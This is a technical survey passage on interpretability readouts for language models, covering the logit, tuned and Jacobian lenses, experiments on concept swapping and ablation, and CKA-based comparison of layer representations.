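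A single logit means little, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. It is better to break down the difference between two tokens' logits by layer. Which layer appears to produce Paris then depends on the token it is compared with. Paris's final logit is 2 higher than Rome's, and all of that lead comes from layer 3. It is 7 higher than the logit for "the", with −1.5 from the state after layer 1, 4.5 from layer 2, and 4 from layer 3.

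In a real model, the final normalisation divides the state by its size, which depends on all the layers together. The usual fix is to hold that divisor at its value from the full run and split the score by layer. This measures only direct contributions. An early layer might copy "France" to the last position and add nothing to the score of "Paris", even though a later layer needs the copy to find the capital.

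### Where the readout fails

The logit lens is equivalent to setting the output of every remaining layer to zero. This is a poor approximation if those layers add roughly the same vector for every prompt. If layer 2 in the example always adds (1.5, 1.5), the lens gives "the" after layer 1 only because it leaves out that constant vector.

The format can also change between layers. Suppose a layer holds the state (−1, 3), which is the final state (3, 1) turned by 90 degrees, and the next layer turns it back. At the first of these layers, the logit lens gives Rome a probability of 98%, although the state fully determines the answer, Paris. The documentation of *Tuned Lens*, a software package, lists rotation, shifting and stretching as the changes to expect from layer to layer.

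This problem is much worse in some model families than in others. On an example text, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token instead of a plausible next word. They also averaged the probability that the lens gives each token over a large body of text, and compared the result with the final layer's average. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits (it is zero for identical distributions). Measured the same way, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, even though the two models are very different in size.

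A bias that large makes the sequence of predictions hard to interpret. If the lens always assigns too little probability to certain tokens in the middle layers, their later rise is predictable and provides no information about the prompt.

Part of the cause is that a few coordinates have very large values at some depths and not at others. Two such coordinates appear at layer 4 of Pythia-12B. Belrose and colleagues removed these coordinates and still found that the statistics of the hidden states drifted steadily with depth and often changed sharply at the last layer.

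### The tuned lens

The *tuned lens* corrects for these changes with a learned matrix A and vector b at each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A·h + b)

Training leaves the model alone and adjusts A and b to minimise the average of

KL(final distribution ‖ tuned-lens distribution)

In the toy model, b = (1.5, 1.5) adds the missing constant. A matrix that turns (−1, 3) back into (3, 1) restores the 88% for Paris. Belrose and colleagues keep the model's own unembedding matrix, because learning a new one for every layer took far more training and often gave worse predictions.

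*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* tested the method on models with up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens's predictions consistently had lower perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) than the logit lens's, and much less bias. The paper also tested whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model. When the directions that mattered most to the lens were removed one at a time at layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89.

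The tuned lens also made prediction depth, the layer where an answer settles, more meaningful. In Pythia-12B, questions with a greater prediction depth tended to be ones the model had learned later in training. With the tuned lens, this correlation was positive on all 11 reported tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, and it was higher than with the logit lens on eight of them. On QQP, a task about duplicate questions, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. That reversal is a reason for caution when measuring prediction depth with the logit lens.

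These scores contain much more information than the top token. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked vision-language models whether an object was in an image and recorded the tuned-lens scores of just two tokens, "yes" and "no", at every layer. Probes on those scores recovered much of what the full hidden states contained, including details the models had not been asked about.

### Reading ahead

Belrose and colleagues argue that training the tuned lens to match the model's own predictions, instead of correct labels, avoids a familiar problem with probes, because the lens isn't rewarded for learning information that isn't in the model. But the final prediction also depends on all the later layers, so training rewards the lens for predicting their effect from an earlier state. For example, an early state might encode only "France" and "capital". Since "Paris" is often the final prediction in such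 contexts, the matrix A can map those cues straight to "Paris" before any layer has retrieved the answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found this in Claude models. On one prompt the model had to arrive at "Mars" on its way to the answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onward. "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks, if at all. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before 58%, but after that it showed both "Mars" and "red". (On a multilingual prompt, it showed the English words "big" and "large" on the way to the answer.)

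The comparison covered six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The tuned lens recovered fewer of these concepts than the logit lens, and almost none on two of the sets. In those two, the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that reports the next token was unlikely to recover the concept. The Jacobian lens, which corrects for changes of format without training on the model's predictions, did best on all six sets.

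The tuned lens matched the model's actual next-token distribution best of the three at every depth, so it is a good way to measure how predictable the output is from a given layer. But it doesn't reliably show which layer performs each step of a computation, because an answer can first appear in the tuned lens well before the model has computed it.

The same comparison found a different problem in the first third of the stack, where the learned matrix A changed almost nothing and removing b made the tuned lens nearly identical to the logit lens. The tuned lens's advantage at those depths came from b, which is the same for every prompt.

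### Guess, then refine

This matters for the best-known recent account of how predictions form, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* by Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), which relies on the tuned lens. They cut off English Wikipedia paragraphs at random points and used the lens to record the top token at every layer of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens in the corpus made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with 33% after the final layer. About 80% of those early predictions had changed by the final layer, as had nearly all the early predictions of rarer tokens. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". They argue that the early layers have gathered little context, so the best available guess is a common token, which later layers replace as context accumulates.

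Counting top tokens exaggerates the pattern. Suppose "the" is the correct prediction 6% of the time, more often than any other token. A well-calibrated forecaster who cannot see the prompt will always give "the" a probability of 6%, so it will always rank first. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues found that the lens gave common tokens about as much probability in each layer as the model did in its final output.

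The guess may therefore come partly from the lens. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with updates for the most frequent token cut by a factor of 1,000, and that token still dominated the early layers, so overexposure to it in training is unlikely to be the cause. A lens trained to match the final distribution could still default to common words when the state contains little other information. However, the early readouts must depend partly on the prompt. A fixed guess would be the same for every prompt, but for about 10% of prompts, the top token in the early layers was outside the 1,000 most common.

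The same doubt applies to the comparison of word classes. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top of the ranking at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. If "the" is the default, it will appear early whenever it is the final prediction, whether or not the model has computed anything.

Their results on factual answers are harder to explain this way, because names are rarely the default. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the first token of a three-token answer such as "New York City" became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. Once "New" is in the prompt, "York" is much easier to predict. Single-token answers appeared at around layer 15.

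The best evidence for two stages comes from questions with fixed options. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four worked examples followed by a question from either MMLU, an exam with options A to D, or SST, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. The valid options rose to the top of the vocabulary ranking in the first half of the layers, then competed with each other in the second half.

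An experiment that didn't use the lens supports this division. Gupta and colleagues copied the hidden state at the answer position of an SST question into the same place while Pythia-6.9B was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it after the transition. The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first showed all the valid options in the top ranks. So the set of possible answers is settled by then, at least in this model, but the experiment does not show when the model picks one.

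### A layer where the answer is fixed

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, claim that the choice happens at one layer. They applied the logit lens to four instruction-tuned models on four multiple-choice datasets, with 100 questions from each, and ranked only the option letters against one another. They define the hard decision layer as the one where the average rank of the option the model finally chooses improves the most.

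Any curve has a steepest step, so this definition would return a layer even for a model whose answers formed gradually. The evidence has to come from the size of the step and from how often it falls in the same place. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, it fell at the model's usual layer. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, where a random guess is right 25% of the time:

| Model | Decision layer | Relative depth | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
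|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 56% | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 63% | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 69% | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 80% | 30% | 56% | 72% |

(The captions in *The Hard Decision Layer* describe the "before" and "after" figures in one place as averages over several layers and in another as values at single layers.)

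Qwen3 4B fits the claim very well. At layer 25, its eventual answer had an average rank of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 0.10, which is what results when that answer already ranks first on 99 of the 100 questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average rank was 1.52 and the standard deviation 0.81. With four options, those figures are only possible if another option ranked above the eventual answer on roughly a third of the questions, so "fixed" is too strong a word for Llama. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that the layers after the decision, up to 44% of the stack in Llama, could be removed with little loss in performance. By their own accuracy figures, removing them would lower Llama's accuracy by 14 to 17 points on three of the four datasets (on the fourth, accuracy fell after the decision layer).

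The decision layer stayed the same when the number of options changed from four to three or five, and fine-tuning moved it in only one of eight cases. The choice of labels had a larger effect. On QASC, a set of science questions, Qwen's accuracy rose by 2 points after the decision layer when the options were labeled A to D, but by 20 points when they were labeled with Roman numerals. The questions were the same, so part of what happens around layer 25 is probably that the model converts an answer into its label.

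This is another possible explanation for the chance-level accuracy in earlier layers. A model may already favour the content of option C before it raises the score of the letter "C", and the logit lens would miss that. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that intermediate layers may favour other forms of the same answer, such as "b" or "second". They also tried open-ended maths problems, where the pattern was weaker, although Qwen's top token still tended to settle around layer 25.

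### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Gupta and colleagues rank the options against the whole vocabulary, while the decision-layer study ranks them only against each other. In the toy case, the first measure detects the change from layer 1 to layer 2, when Paris and Rome both overtake "the". The second detects the change from layer 2 to layer 3, when Paris pulls ahead of Rome. A model can gather the options in the first half of its layers and then choose between them at 56% to 80% of its depth.

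The results differ mainly in the layers after that. In Pythia-6.9B, the leading option on the exam questions kept changing in the later layers, and on film reviews "positive" led on average until the last layer. In Qwen3 4B, the order of the options hardly changed after layer 25. Some of this difference may come from averaging. Gupta and colleagues plot each option's average rank over all questions, which can show no clear winner even if the answer to every question settled early.

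The models also differ greatly in ability. Belrose and colleagues measured Pythia-12B, a larger relative of Pythia-6.9B, at 32% on the science exam ARC-Challenge, not far above chance. A model that can't answer most of the questions has little basis for settling on an answer at any layer. But Llama 3.1 8B is much stronger, and its answers still often changed after its decision layer, so ability can't be the whole explanation.

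A sharp decision is therefore well supported for Qwen3 4B with lettered options, while gradual refinement describes Llama better. Measuring the prediction depth of every question in one model, with both lenses, would compare the two accounts most directly. If most questions settled within a layer or two of each other under both lenses, that would be good evidence for a common decision layer. If they did so only under the logit lens, the jump could mark the depth at which the answer becomes readable as a letter.

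## The Jacobian lens, a readout corrected for change between layers

The logit lens can fail when later layers change the format of a hidden state. The tuned lens corrects for this, but it often shows the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, bases its correction on how the later layers respond to a small change in the state. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and most of their results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

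### When later layers swap two axes

The three-token toy model has the unembedding rows (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (−1, −1) for "the". Suppose a middle layer stores Paris along (0, 1), the unembedding direction for Rome, and later layers swap the two coordinates. A state of (1, 3) at the middle layer then becomes (3, 1) at the end.

The logit lens leaves out the swap, so it gives Rome a probability of 88%. The J-lens accounts for the swap by using the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final coordinates with respect to the middle-layer coordinates. A small increase in the first coordinate at the middle layer produces an equal increase in the second coordinate at the end, and a small increase in the second produces an equal increase in the first. The Jacobian therefore has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying it by the middle-layer vector (1, 3) gives (3, 1), and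 applying the unembedding matrix then gives Paris a probability of 88%.

Swapping coordinates is linear, so this Jacobian is the same for every state. Real layers are not linear, and their derivatives differ between prompts and positions. Gurnee and colleagues average them:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

The average covers the positions t in a text, every position t′ from t onward, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens that resemble the model's pretraining data. The readout is

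lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l) · h))

With the identity matrix in place of J(l), this is the logit lens. (For Sonnet 4.5, "final" means the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.)

The J-lens corrects for rotation and stretching, but unlike the tuned lens, which has an added vector b, it ignores any fixed vector that later layers add to every state, because the derivative of a constant is zero. It also predicts the model's next token worse than the other two lenses through most of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues accept this because they want to see the intermediate steps of a computation rather than its output.

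### What the average removes

The Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the use that this prompt makes of the concept. An invented example shows how averaging separates them. The numbers are the amounts by which a small push along a "spider" direction raises each token's logit, either immediately or later in the text:

| The prompt asks for | "spider" | "8" | "silk" |
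|---|---|---|---|
| The animal's name | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Its number of legs | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| What it spins | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

On the second prompt alone, the direction seems to mean "8", but in the average "spider" ranks first. With more varied prompts, the effects on "8" and "silk" would shrink further, because few texts require going from "spider" to a number. Including later positions also helps, since a model may output a word only several tokens after it has computed the concept.

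On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. It can also show several steps in order. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. In the J-lens, 21 reached the top rank at around 71% of the depth, 42 reached it about 8 percentage points later, and 49 reached it only in the last layers.

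The lens takes fairly little compute to fit. Each text requires one backward pass per number in the hidden state, and ten texts were enough for the lens to beat the logit and tuned lenses at recovering intermediate concepts. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted it to all 63 source layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an open 64-layer model, in about three hours with 1,000 prompts.

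### The J-space

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J(l) gives one vector per token, its *J-lens vector*, which is the direction at layer l that most increases the model's average tendency to say the token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so almost any state is a weighted sum of enough J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of states that are weighted sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with nonnegative weights. The J-space part of a state is the nearest such sum, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting it.

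The limit of 25 comes from reconstructing states by adding J-lens vectors one at a time until another vector helped no more than a random direction would. The median number of vectors was close to zero in the first third of the layers and around 25 in the middle ones. The selected vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the states, beyond what random directions explained.

Twenty-five active directions may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read lists of unrelated words, about six of the words it had read so far ranked in the lens's top 25 somewhere in the middle layers, and only one or two did at any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole 80-word list ranked in the top 25 somewhere in those layers once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. The model was probably representing the category "animal" through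 the directions of many animals at once.

### Three blocks of layers

The J-lens vectors of Sonnet 4.5 form three blocks of layers with similar geometry (by CKA, a similarity score between layers). The first covers about a third of the stack, the second most of the rest, and the third only the last few layers. Four other measures change at about the same depths:

| Measure | First third | About 38% to 92% | Last layers |
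|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | Rises | Falls |
| Autocorrelation | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Dimensionality of the J-lens vectors | Low | High | Higher still |

Next-token accuracy is the share of positions where the lens's top tokens include the model's own prediction. It jumps near the final layers, which shows that the readout there mostly reflects the next word.

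Excess kurtosis measures how far a few tokens stand out from the rest, and it is zero for scores that follow a bell curve. If 50,000 scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising five of them to 20 brings the excess kurtosis to about 15. A value near zero in the first third therefore means the lens's scores look like noise.

Autocorrelation measures how often the lens's top token stays the same at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions. A high value suggests content that lasts longer than a word, such as a topic. For example, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly". Partway through "crookedly", the top token was "orange" across a range of layers. In the final layers it switched to "edly", the rest of the word.

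Dimensionality is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variation among the J-lens vectors. When it is low, the vectors for different words lie mostly in a small part of the space.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the layers from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth hold persistent, abstract content. They call these layers the workspace and compare them with the global workspace theory of consciousness, in which many specialised brain processes share a small store of information. The borders are approximate. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, about 4 percentage points apart, which makes transitions look sharper than they are, and in some models the change was more gradual.

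A bigger problem with the early border is that CKA and dimensionality describe the J-lens vectors, not the contents of the model's states. If the vectors for "spider" and "ant" are nearly the same in the early layers, the lens can barely distinguish the words there, even if the model represents them differently. The first third of the layers could then look empty because of the lens.

### Blending two countries

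A separate experiment tests the early border without the lens. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the blank with a blend of two countries' embeddings:

(1 − α) · e(B) + α · e(A)

They used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, which gives 640 combinations, and varied α from 0 to 1. At every layer they measured how far the hidden state lay along the line from the state for pure B to the state for pure A:

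share = (h − h(B)) · (h(A) − h(B)) / ‖h(A) − h(B)‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rose roughly in proportion to the amount of A in the input, so an input with 30% of A gave a state about 30% of the way from B to A. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, the state stayed near one country until α reached a threshold, then switched sharply to the other.

The threshold formed over multiple layers. The range of α over which the share went from 10% to 90% narrowed steeply between 21% and 42% of the depth. For the most ambiguous blends, about halfway through the stack, the J-space part of the state was close to one country or the other in most trials, but the rest of the state was still near the midpoint between the two in many.

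This is the best evidence that something in the model itself changes at about the depth where the lens becomes readable. It doesn't show that the earlier layers lack concepts, because a model trained only on whole tokens might push an impossible blend towards a familiar word as part of ordinary word recognition. Testing country names at a single position also can't show whether other kinds of content settle at the same depth.

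### Swapping concepts

To test whether the model uses the J-space, the researchers swapped one concept for another and let the remaining layers run. They calculated the state h's coordinates along the two concepts' J-lens vectors, c = V⁺h, where V has those vectors as its columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse. They then swapped the two coordinates. For example, a state with coordinates of 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant" would end up with 0.5 for "spider" and 3 for "ant", while everything outside those two directions stayed the same. This swap changed the answer to the question about legs from "8" to "6".

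Another experiment compared the J-space with the rest of the state. The model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. For each item, the researchers took the state after the prompt "Tell me about" plus the item's name, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They split the result into its J-space part and the remainder, and scaled both to the same size. Swapping one item for another along the J-space part moved the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping along the remainder did so in only 5%, although the remainder held about 93% of the variance. That 5% fell to zero when the researchers held the J-space coordinates fixed, so the swaps along the remainder had worked by changing the J-space in later layers.

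Some of this advantage follows from the definition of J-lens vectors as the directions that make the model output particular words. Multi-step questions are a fairer test, since the swapped concept is not the answer. For 90 such questions, the researchers used averaged states, rather than the lens, to find the representation of each unstated intermediate concept, such as "China". Swapping the part of this representation in J-space changed the top answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, or 6% when the J-space part was held fixed. In a related test, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model computes the answer from the intermediate concept.

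The model can also use one vector to answer several questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. A larger test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions and 12 swaps for each group. The swap put the right new answer first in 76 of the 192 trials at normal strength, and in 101 at double strength. Results varied widely between groups. At normal strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was weak in the J-lens. The model may do arithmetic on small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for number words.

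### Removing the J-space

In the ablation experiments, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a range of middle layers. They spared the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer. Ablating the widest range of layers brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero. Performance on multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage was almost unaffected. Performance on translation, summarisation and trivia recall fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

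The tasks that survived mostly have few possible answers or contain the answer in the prompt, so the format may explain part of the difference. A test on eight passages avoids this problem by keeping the text the same and changing the task. For a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made the model name French as the language and, when asked for a famous author in that language, give Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens in both tasks, so a word in the readout may have no effect on the task.

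The same concept can also serve different functions at different depths. In a test of 63 items, the model read a description of a country, such as a sentence mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the described country's J-lens vector between 38% and 54% of the depth left the model's ability to name it largely intact, but made the model about five times as likely to say it when it was supposed to name another. Removing the vector between 75% and 92% made the model less likely to say the described country in either task. So the model seems to need the earlier representation to suppress a word and the later one to say it.

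### Words the lens does not have

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so on a transcript about blackmail it can show the fragment "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. It also doesn't show how the tokens it lists relate to each other, even if "spider", "legs" and "eight" all rank high.

Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for about 12,700 whole words by averaging the states at the end of passages that lead up to each word. These vectors recovered "blackmail" and "photosynthesis". On questions with hidden intermediates of one to four tokens, the vectors did about as well on long words as on short ones, while the J-lens did sharply worse as the words got longer. A concept missing from the J-lens at some layer may therefore be absent, or it may just lack a one-token name. Like the tuned lens, however, the whole-word vectors sometimes show the answer too early.

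### Which directions survive averaging

Averaging can also hide content. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the individual Jacobians. They show this halfway through the layers of four open language models by comparing how strongly the average and individual Jacobians stretch their main directions.

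They then work out which directions the average favours. For a direction v of length 1, the size of the lens's response is

‖J · v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the effect on the final state. The lag coherence ρ_τ is 1 if the effect points the same way at every later position and lower if it changes from position to position. The context coherence ρ_c measures the same agreement across contexts. For example, a direction's effect may have size 2 in every prompt but point one way in half of them and the opposite way in the other half. Then a is 2, ρ_c is 0, and the lens misses the direction completely. A rule like "today is opposite day" could cause this reversal, because the model would have to process the same concept differently when the rule applies.

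None of the three factors depends on how much a state varies along v, which helps explain why the J-space holds a small share of the variance. Suppose that states vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and that later layers use only the second. The average Jacobian then picks out the second axis, which holds about 1% of the variance. If later layers used only the first axis, the Jacobian would pick out that one, which holds about 99%. The variance share is therefore a poor measure of how important the J-space is to the model.

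Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained on sequences with three hidden variables. They varied how long each variable lasted, how fast it changed between positions, and how often another part of the sequence reversed its meaning. The lens's main directions matched the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run. The results were noisier when they varied the reversals. Context coherence was much higher than predicted for the variable whose meaning reversed half the time, and lower than predicted for the more consistent ones. The formula describes any average Jacobian, but only results from toy models support using it to predict what the lens will find.

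The theory is especially relevant to the autocorrelation measure. Averaging over later positions favours content that persists, so finding persistent content is partly a result of the method. This bias applies at every depth, however, so it doesn't by itself explain a sharp rise at about 38% depth. Gurnee and colleagues also got qualitatively similar results with a version of the lens that counted only effects on the current position.

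### Beyond Claude

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared J-lens vectors across 23 open language models from five families to test whether the models arrange the same 1,456 words in the same relative positions. Similarity between models from different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of the depth, where 1 means identical arrangements. Comparing only the unembedding matrices gave 0.64, so the J-lens vectors in late layers share structure that the output vocabulary alone doesn't account for. A rotation fitted on some words could also map another word's vector from one model into a second and steer the second model with it. These results make it unlikely that the lens works only on Claude. But the similarity scores can't confirm a border at 38% of the depth, because they rose steadily with depth and compare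 the arrangement of words rather than the content of the states.

Wang and Reid asked Qwen3.6-27B what the largest land animal eats, then looked in the J-space for related words that were in neither the prompt nor the reply. These words were present from layer 24 to layer 48 of 64, or 38% to 75% of the depth. They were absent below layer 20, though that result depended on how strongly a direction had to be active to count. The onset is close to the one in Claude, but this is a single prompt. Some of the words also remained near the final layers, whereas on a prompt about a sport, such words were gone from the last eight layers.

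Wang and Reid's main experiments used *looped* transformers, which run the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B runs a stack of 48 layers four times. A J-lens aimed at the end of the fourth pass showed only punctuation in the first three passes. They fitted separate lenses aimed at the end of each pass and gave the model a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot. With these lenses, "Italy" was readable by the second pass. The first lens missed it because Ouro is trained to turn its state into a next-word prediction at the end of every pass. The next pass then has to rebuild the concept, and the lens, an average linear map, can't capture that step.

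In the tests, Huginn-0125 runs a core of four layers 16 times, without such a step between runs. The J-lens could read content only within about two runs of its target. On a question whose answer was Tokyo, a lens aimed at run 4 showed the answer in runs 2 and 3, while a lens aimed at run 8 showed it in run 7. Content seemed to build up over the runs with only four lenses, but it stayed roughly level until the final layers when a lens was aimed at every run. The apparent growth came from differences in how far each layer was from the lens's target.

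Even then, a concept that stays readable may not be stored. Huginn receives the encoded prompt again at every run. When the researchers cut off that input from run 8 onward, the answer's median rank worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one run, so the model had been recomputing the answer each time.

Distance from the final layer matters in ordinary transformers too. In Qwen, 39 layers before the end, the Jacobians of different prompts mostly cancelled out when averaged. The J-lens's top token matched the model's final output only 2% of the time, yet "Italy" was still recoverable on the riddle. A few directions that agree across prompts can survive the averaging when nearly everything else cancels, but the early layers are even further from the end.

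This leaves open what the first third of Claude's layers represent. Researchers could fit a J-lens from those layers to a layer just inside the readable band, a much shorter distance than the original lens covers. They could then check whether the translated state contains a concept's known J-lens vector. If "spider" appears well before 38% of the depth, then the start of the readable band mainly reflects how far back the original lens can read. If it doesn't, there is a much stronger case that the concept forms at about that depth.

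## Comparing layers by the shape of their representations

Researchers use probes and vocabulary readouts to look for particular content in a layer. They can also compare how layers arrange the same set of texts: which ones lie close together or far apart, and how many directions they spread over. This requires neither labels nor a vocabulary, so it is an easy first look at a new model, but the scores are easy to over-interpret.

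### Similarities between inputs instead of coordinates

The 17th number of a hidden state at layer 10 need not correspond to the 17th number at layer 20, because the layers in between may have rotated the state. Hidden states from two different models may not have the same number of dimensions. But a rotation doesn't change the distances between the hidden states of different inputs. If the state for "The cat slept" is closer to the state for "The dog slept" than to the state for "Interest rates rose", it will still be closer after a rotation.

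*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) compares two layers by measuring the similarity of every pair of inputs within each layer, then comparing the two tables of similarities. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers use *representational similarity analysis* (RSA) to compare one brain area with another, one species with another, and brains with neural networks.

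Their score is linear *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). Let X have one row per input and one column per feature at one layer, and let Y hold the same inputs at another layer. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of their dot product in one layer times their dot product in the other. The denominator removes the overall scale and keeps the score between 0 and 1.

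Suppose a layer with a single feature gives three inputs the values −1, 0 and 1. Another layer has a copy rotated into two dimensions, with values (−0.6, −0.8), (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The entries of YᵀX are 1.2 and 1.6, and their squares add up to 4. Both terms in the denominator are 2, so the CKA is 4/(2 × 2) = 1.

A third layer gives the inputs the values 1, −2 and 1. The dot product with (−1, 0, 1) is −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so the CKA is 0. The first and third inputs were the furthest apart in the original layer, but here they have the same value. The new feature is still a function of the old one, 3x² − 2, where x is the old feature. Two layers can therefore have a CKA of 0 even when one is computed entirely from the other.

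CKA is designed to ignore rotation but not uneven stretching. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score unaffected by every invertible linear map can't tell representations apart once there are at least as many features as inputs. With 4,096 features, such a score couldn't compare representations on 4,096 texts or fewer. They also trained ten image networks from different random starting weights and looked for each layer's counterpart in the other networks. Linear CKA identified the counterpart 99.3% of the time, while scores based on canonical correlation, an older method, did so at most 15.1% of the time. But on transformers, all the methods did reasonably well, and CKA had no such advantage.

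### Blocks in a heatmap

Researchers usually plot CKA as a square heatmap, in which the colour at row i and column j gives the similarity between layers i and j. The diagonal is always 1. A bright square along the diagonal, or *block*, is a range of layers that arrange the inputs in much the same way. (The three blocks in Claude's J-lens came from a comparison of token directions, not hidden states.)

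High CKA shows that two layers have similar geometry, but it doesn't show that one copies the other. For this reason, *No Free Efficiency* (2026) cautions against concluding that the layers inside a block do very little. CKA also barely reacts to small changes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) gives a bound in which the score's shortfall from 1 grows with the square of the size of the change.

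The three-input example shows how small changes add up. Suppose each layer adds the same multiple of (1, −2, 1), a tenth as long as the original feature (−1, 0, 1). Every pair of neighbouring layers then has a CKA of at least 0.99, but after ten layers the CKA with the starting point is 0.50.

Neighbouring layers of a transformer look alike because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Kornblith and colleagues saw this effect in residual image networks. Activations just after a residual addition resembled each other across layers, but activations inside the blocks did not, which gave the similarity heatmap a grid pattern. One check is to compute CKA on what each layer adds as well as on the stream itself. Another is to compare pairs of layers that are equally far apart. If layers 10 and 14 are much less alike than layers 6 and 10 or layers 14 and 18, there is a real border between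 layers 10 and 14 rather than gradual drift.

A block of similar layers can indicate wasted depth, but confirming this requires separate evidence. In an image network that Kornblith and colleagues made eight times deeper, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. They then trained a probe on every layer and found that accuracy stopped improving before the halfway point of the network.

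### What other measures detect

RSA often compares the two lists of pairwise similarities by rank correlation, so it ignores any changes in the similarities that preserve their order. A researcher can also correlate a layer's list with the similarities predicted by a hypothesis, such as that texts with the same emotion, or problems that follow the same abstract rule, have similar representations.

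Nearest-neighbour overlap compares only each input's nearest neighbours at two layers. If 10 of a text's 20 nearest neighbours at one layer are still among its 20 nearest at the next, the two sets share 10 of 30 distinct texts, an overlap of 0.33. This measure detects local regrouping that CKA can miss, since CKA depends mostly on large distances. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid, CKNNA, which restricts CKA to pairs that are near neighbours in both layers. Local scores also depend more on the choice of inputs. In tests on image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while the most local version of CKA needed 30,000.

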